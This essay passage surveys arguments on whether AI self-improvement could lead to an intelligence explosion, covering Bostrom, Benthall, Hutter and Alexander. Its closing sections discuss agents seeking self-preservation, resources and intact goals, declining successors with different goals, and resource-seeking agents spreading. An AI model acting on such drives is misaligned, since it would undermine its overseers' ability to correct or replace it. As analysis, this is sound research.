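*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of change of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant amount each year.

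Benthall observes that an intelligence explosion depends only on the domains relevant to improving intelligence, so researchers can ask how hard progress is in each one. He examines prediction, which a system can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. A system can't get better starting assumptions just by thinking, and its data has to come from the outside world. He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself. His argument is persuasive for an isolated program, but an AI with money could buy hardware and run experiments, and these limits matter only if the system is already close to them.

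### What would be exploding?

Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion but thinks it leaves unclear what would be growing. He imagines a society of software agents whose computing power increases. If the extra power goes into running more agents, each one is as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the size of a group and the quality of its decisions. He considers an explosion implausible if computing power is fixed, even if the agents find better algorithms. So an explosion could be an increase in the number of agents, their speed or what each one can do, and an increase in one doesn't guarantee an increase in the others.

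Each agent's ability may also have a ceiling. On the Legg–Hutter measure, no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter illustrates the effect of a ceiling with a world that contains only chess, where perfect play has an intelligence of 1. If the best program at time t has an intelligence of t, intelligence approaches 1 without exploding. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs' scores go to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible.

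The other scale matters when errors accumulate. An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes a task of 100 independent steps about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. The last two agents differ by less than one percentage point per step, but only the second is reliable over the whole task. Hutter makes a related point about competition, where a tiny lead can decide who wins everything.

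A ceiling also affects Chalmers's argument, because an ability with a maximum can't rise above every level. Chalmers allows for this by requiring only that the abilities reach a level far above the human one. Whether there is that much room above the human level depends on the ability, and in tic-tac-toe there is none. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving goals in general, though he says he can't rule it out.

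### Can a designer know its creation too well?

Alexander (2019) raises a stranger objection in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*. He argues that under certain conditions, a designer is always more intelligent than what it designs.

Alexander measures an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all those the agent knows how to represent. Ordinals are numbers that continue past all the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω × 2 and ω². Alexander represents them with computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0. A program that prints other programs of this kind represents the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs, so one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever represents ω. Naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity, because every method of producing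 them has a limit, and going past it requires inventing a new method.

Suppose that agent A knows agent B's code and knows that everything B believes is true. A can write a program that prints every ordinal program that B will ever recognize. Since A knows that B makes no mistakes, it knows that its own program is also valid, and this program stands for an ordinal above all of B's. So A is more intelligent than B. A designer presumably knows the code of its creation and has made sure that its mathematical beliefs are true, so on this measure it can't design anything more intelligent than itself. A chain of such designers can't continue forever, because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. It could still be extremely long, since the first step down from ω can be to a million or any other finite number.

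The conclusion depends on strong idealizations:

- Each agent sits in isolation forever, with unlimited time, and gets credit for everything it would eventually work out.
- It never believes anything false, and it draws every logical conclusion from what it knows.
- The designer knows the successor's full code and knows that the successor is truthful.

Alexander points out that two designers could get around the last condition by each writing half of a system and keeping that half secret, so that neither knows the whole code. Ordinary AI development already violates the condition, because a language model's developers have access to all its weights but also know that it sometimes asserts falsehoods.

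The assumption of unlimited time is even less realistic. A chess programmer with unlimited time could work out by hand every move the program would make, but would lose to it in an actual game. Similarly, a successor could rank below its designer on Alexander's measure and still do far better research in a year. If both measures counted as dimensions, the two agents would be incomparable, but Chalmers's premise about design ability would be unaffected. Alexander says his results suggest scepticism about an explosion but don't rule one out. He also thinks real intelligence probably can't be ranked on a single scale, and compares his measure to an IQ score.

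### What a self-improving agent would keep

So far, nothing guarantees that each generation will be better at everything, and the agent might not even aim for that. Here are three invented designs for an agent whose only goal is to prove theorems.

| Design | Theorem proving | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10 | 6 |
| Successor A | 14 | 6 |
| Successor B | 20 | 3 |

Only A is a Pareto improvement, but the agent would prove more theorems with B, so it should choose B. If it could have 20 in theorem proving and 6 in conversation without using extra resources, it would have no reason to give up conversation. In practice, keeping an ability takes training or computing power that could go towards the goal.

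The agent might choose A if it needed people to pay for its computers, because conversation would then help it prove theorems indirectly. Some abilities are useful in this way for almost any goal. Benthall summarizes Bostrom's list of things that agents with very different goals would seek, which includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Any abilities the agent loses are therefore likely to be ones that help with none of these. The agent might keep its skill at explaining itself to people only as long as it depended on them.

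If an agent always chooses successors that are better at what its goal requires, no earlier version can dominate a later one on any list of abilities that includes this one. But the later version may not dominate the earlier one either, because its other abilities can decline with each generation, as in the model where the second ability lost 5% each time.

An agent might also turn down a Pareto improvement. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's goals intact, and a successor that was better at everything but had different goals would be a poor choice for an agent that cared about theorems. Chalmers counts this kind of reluctance among the defeaters, because advanced systems may realize that creating successors isn't in their interests.

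People still choose what AI systems are good at. According to thezvi, Claude Opus 5 matches or beats the earlier Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. The gap was a safety measure, so Anthropic would have considered an update that closed it a change for the worse.

Hutter expects that in a society of AI agents, those that want computing resources will get more of them and spread, while the others die out, whatever goals their designers intended. Selection would then preserve the abilities that help agents win resources. Those abilities needn't include much intelligence, since Hutter notes that bacteria survive and replicate quite successfully.
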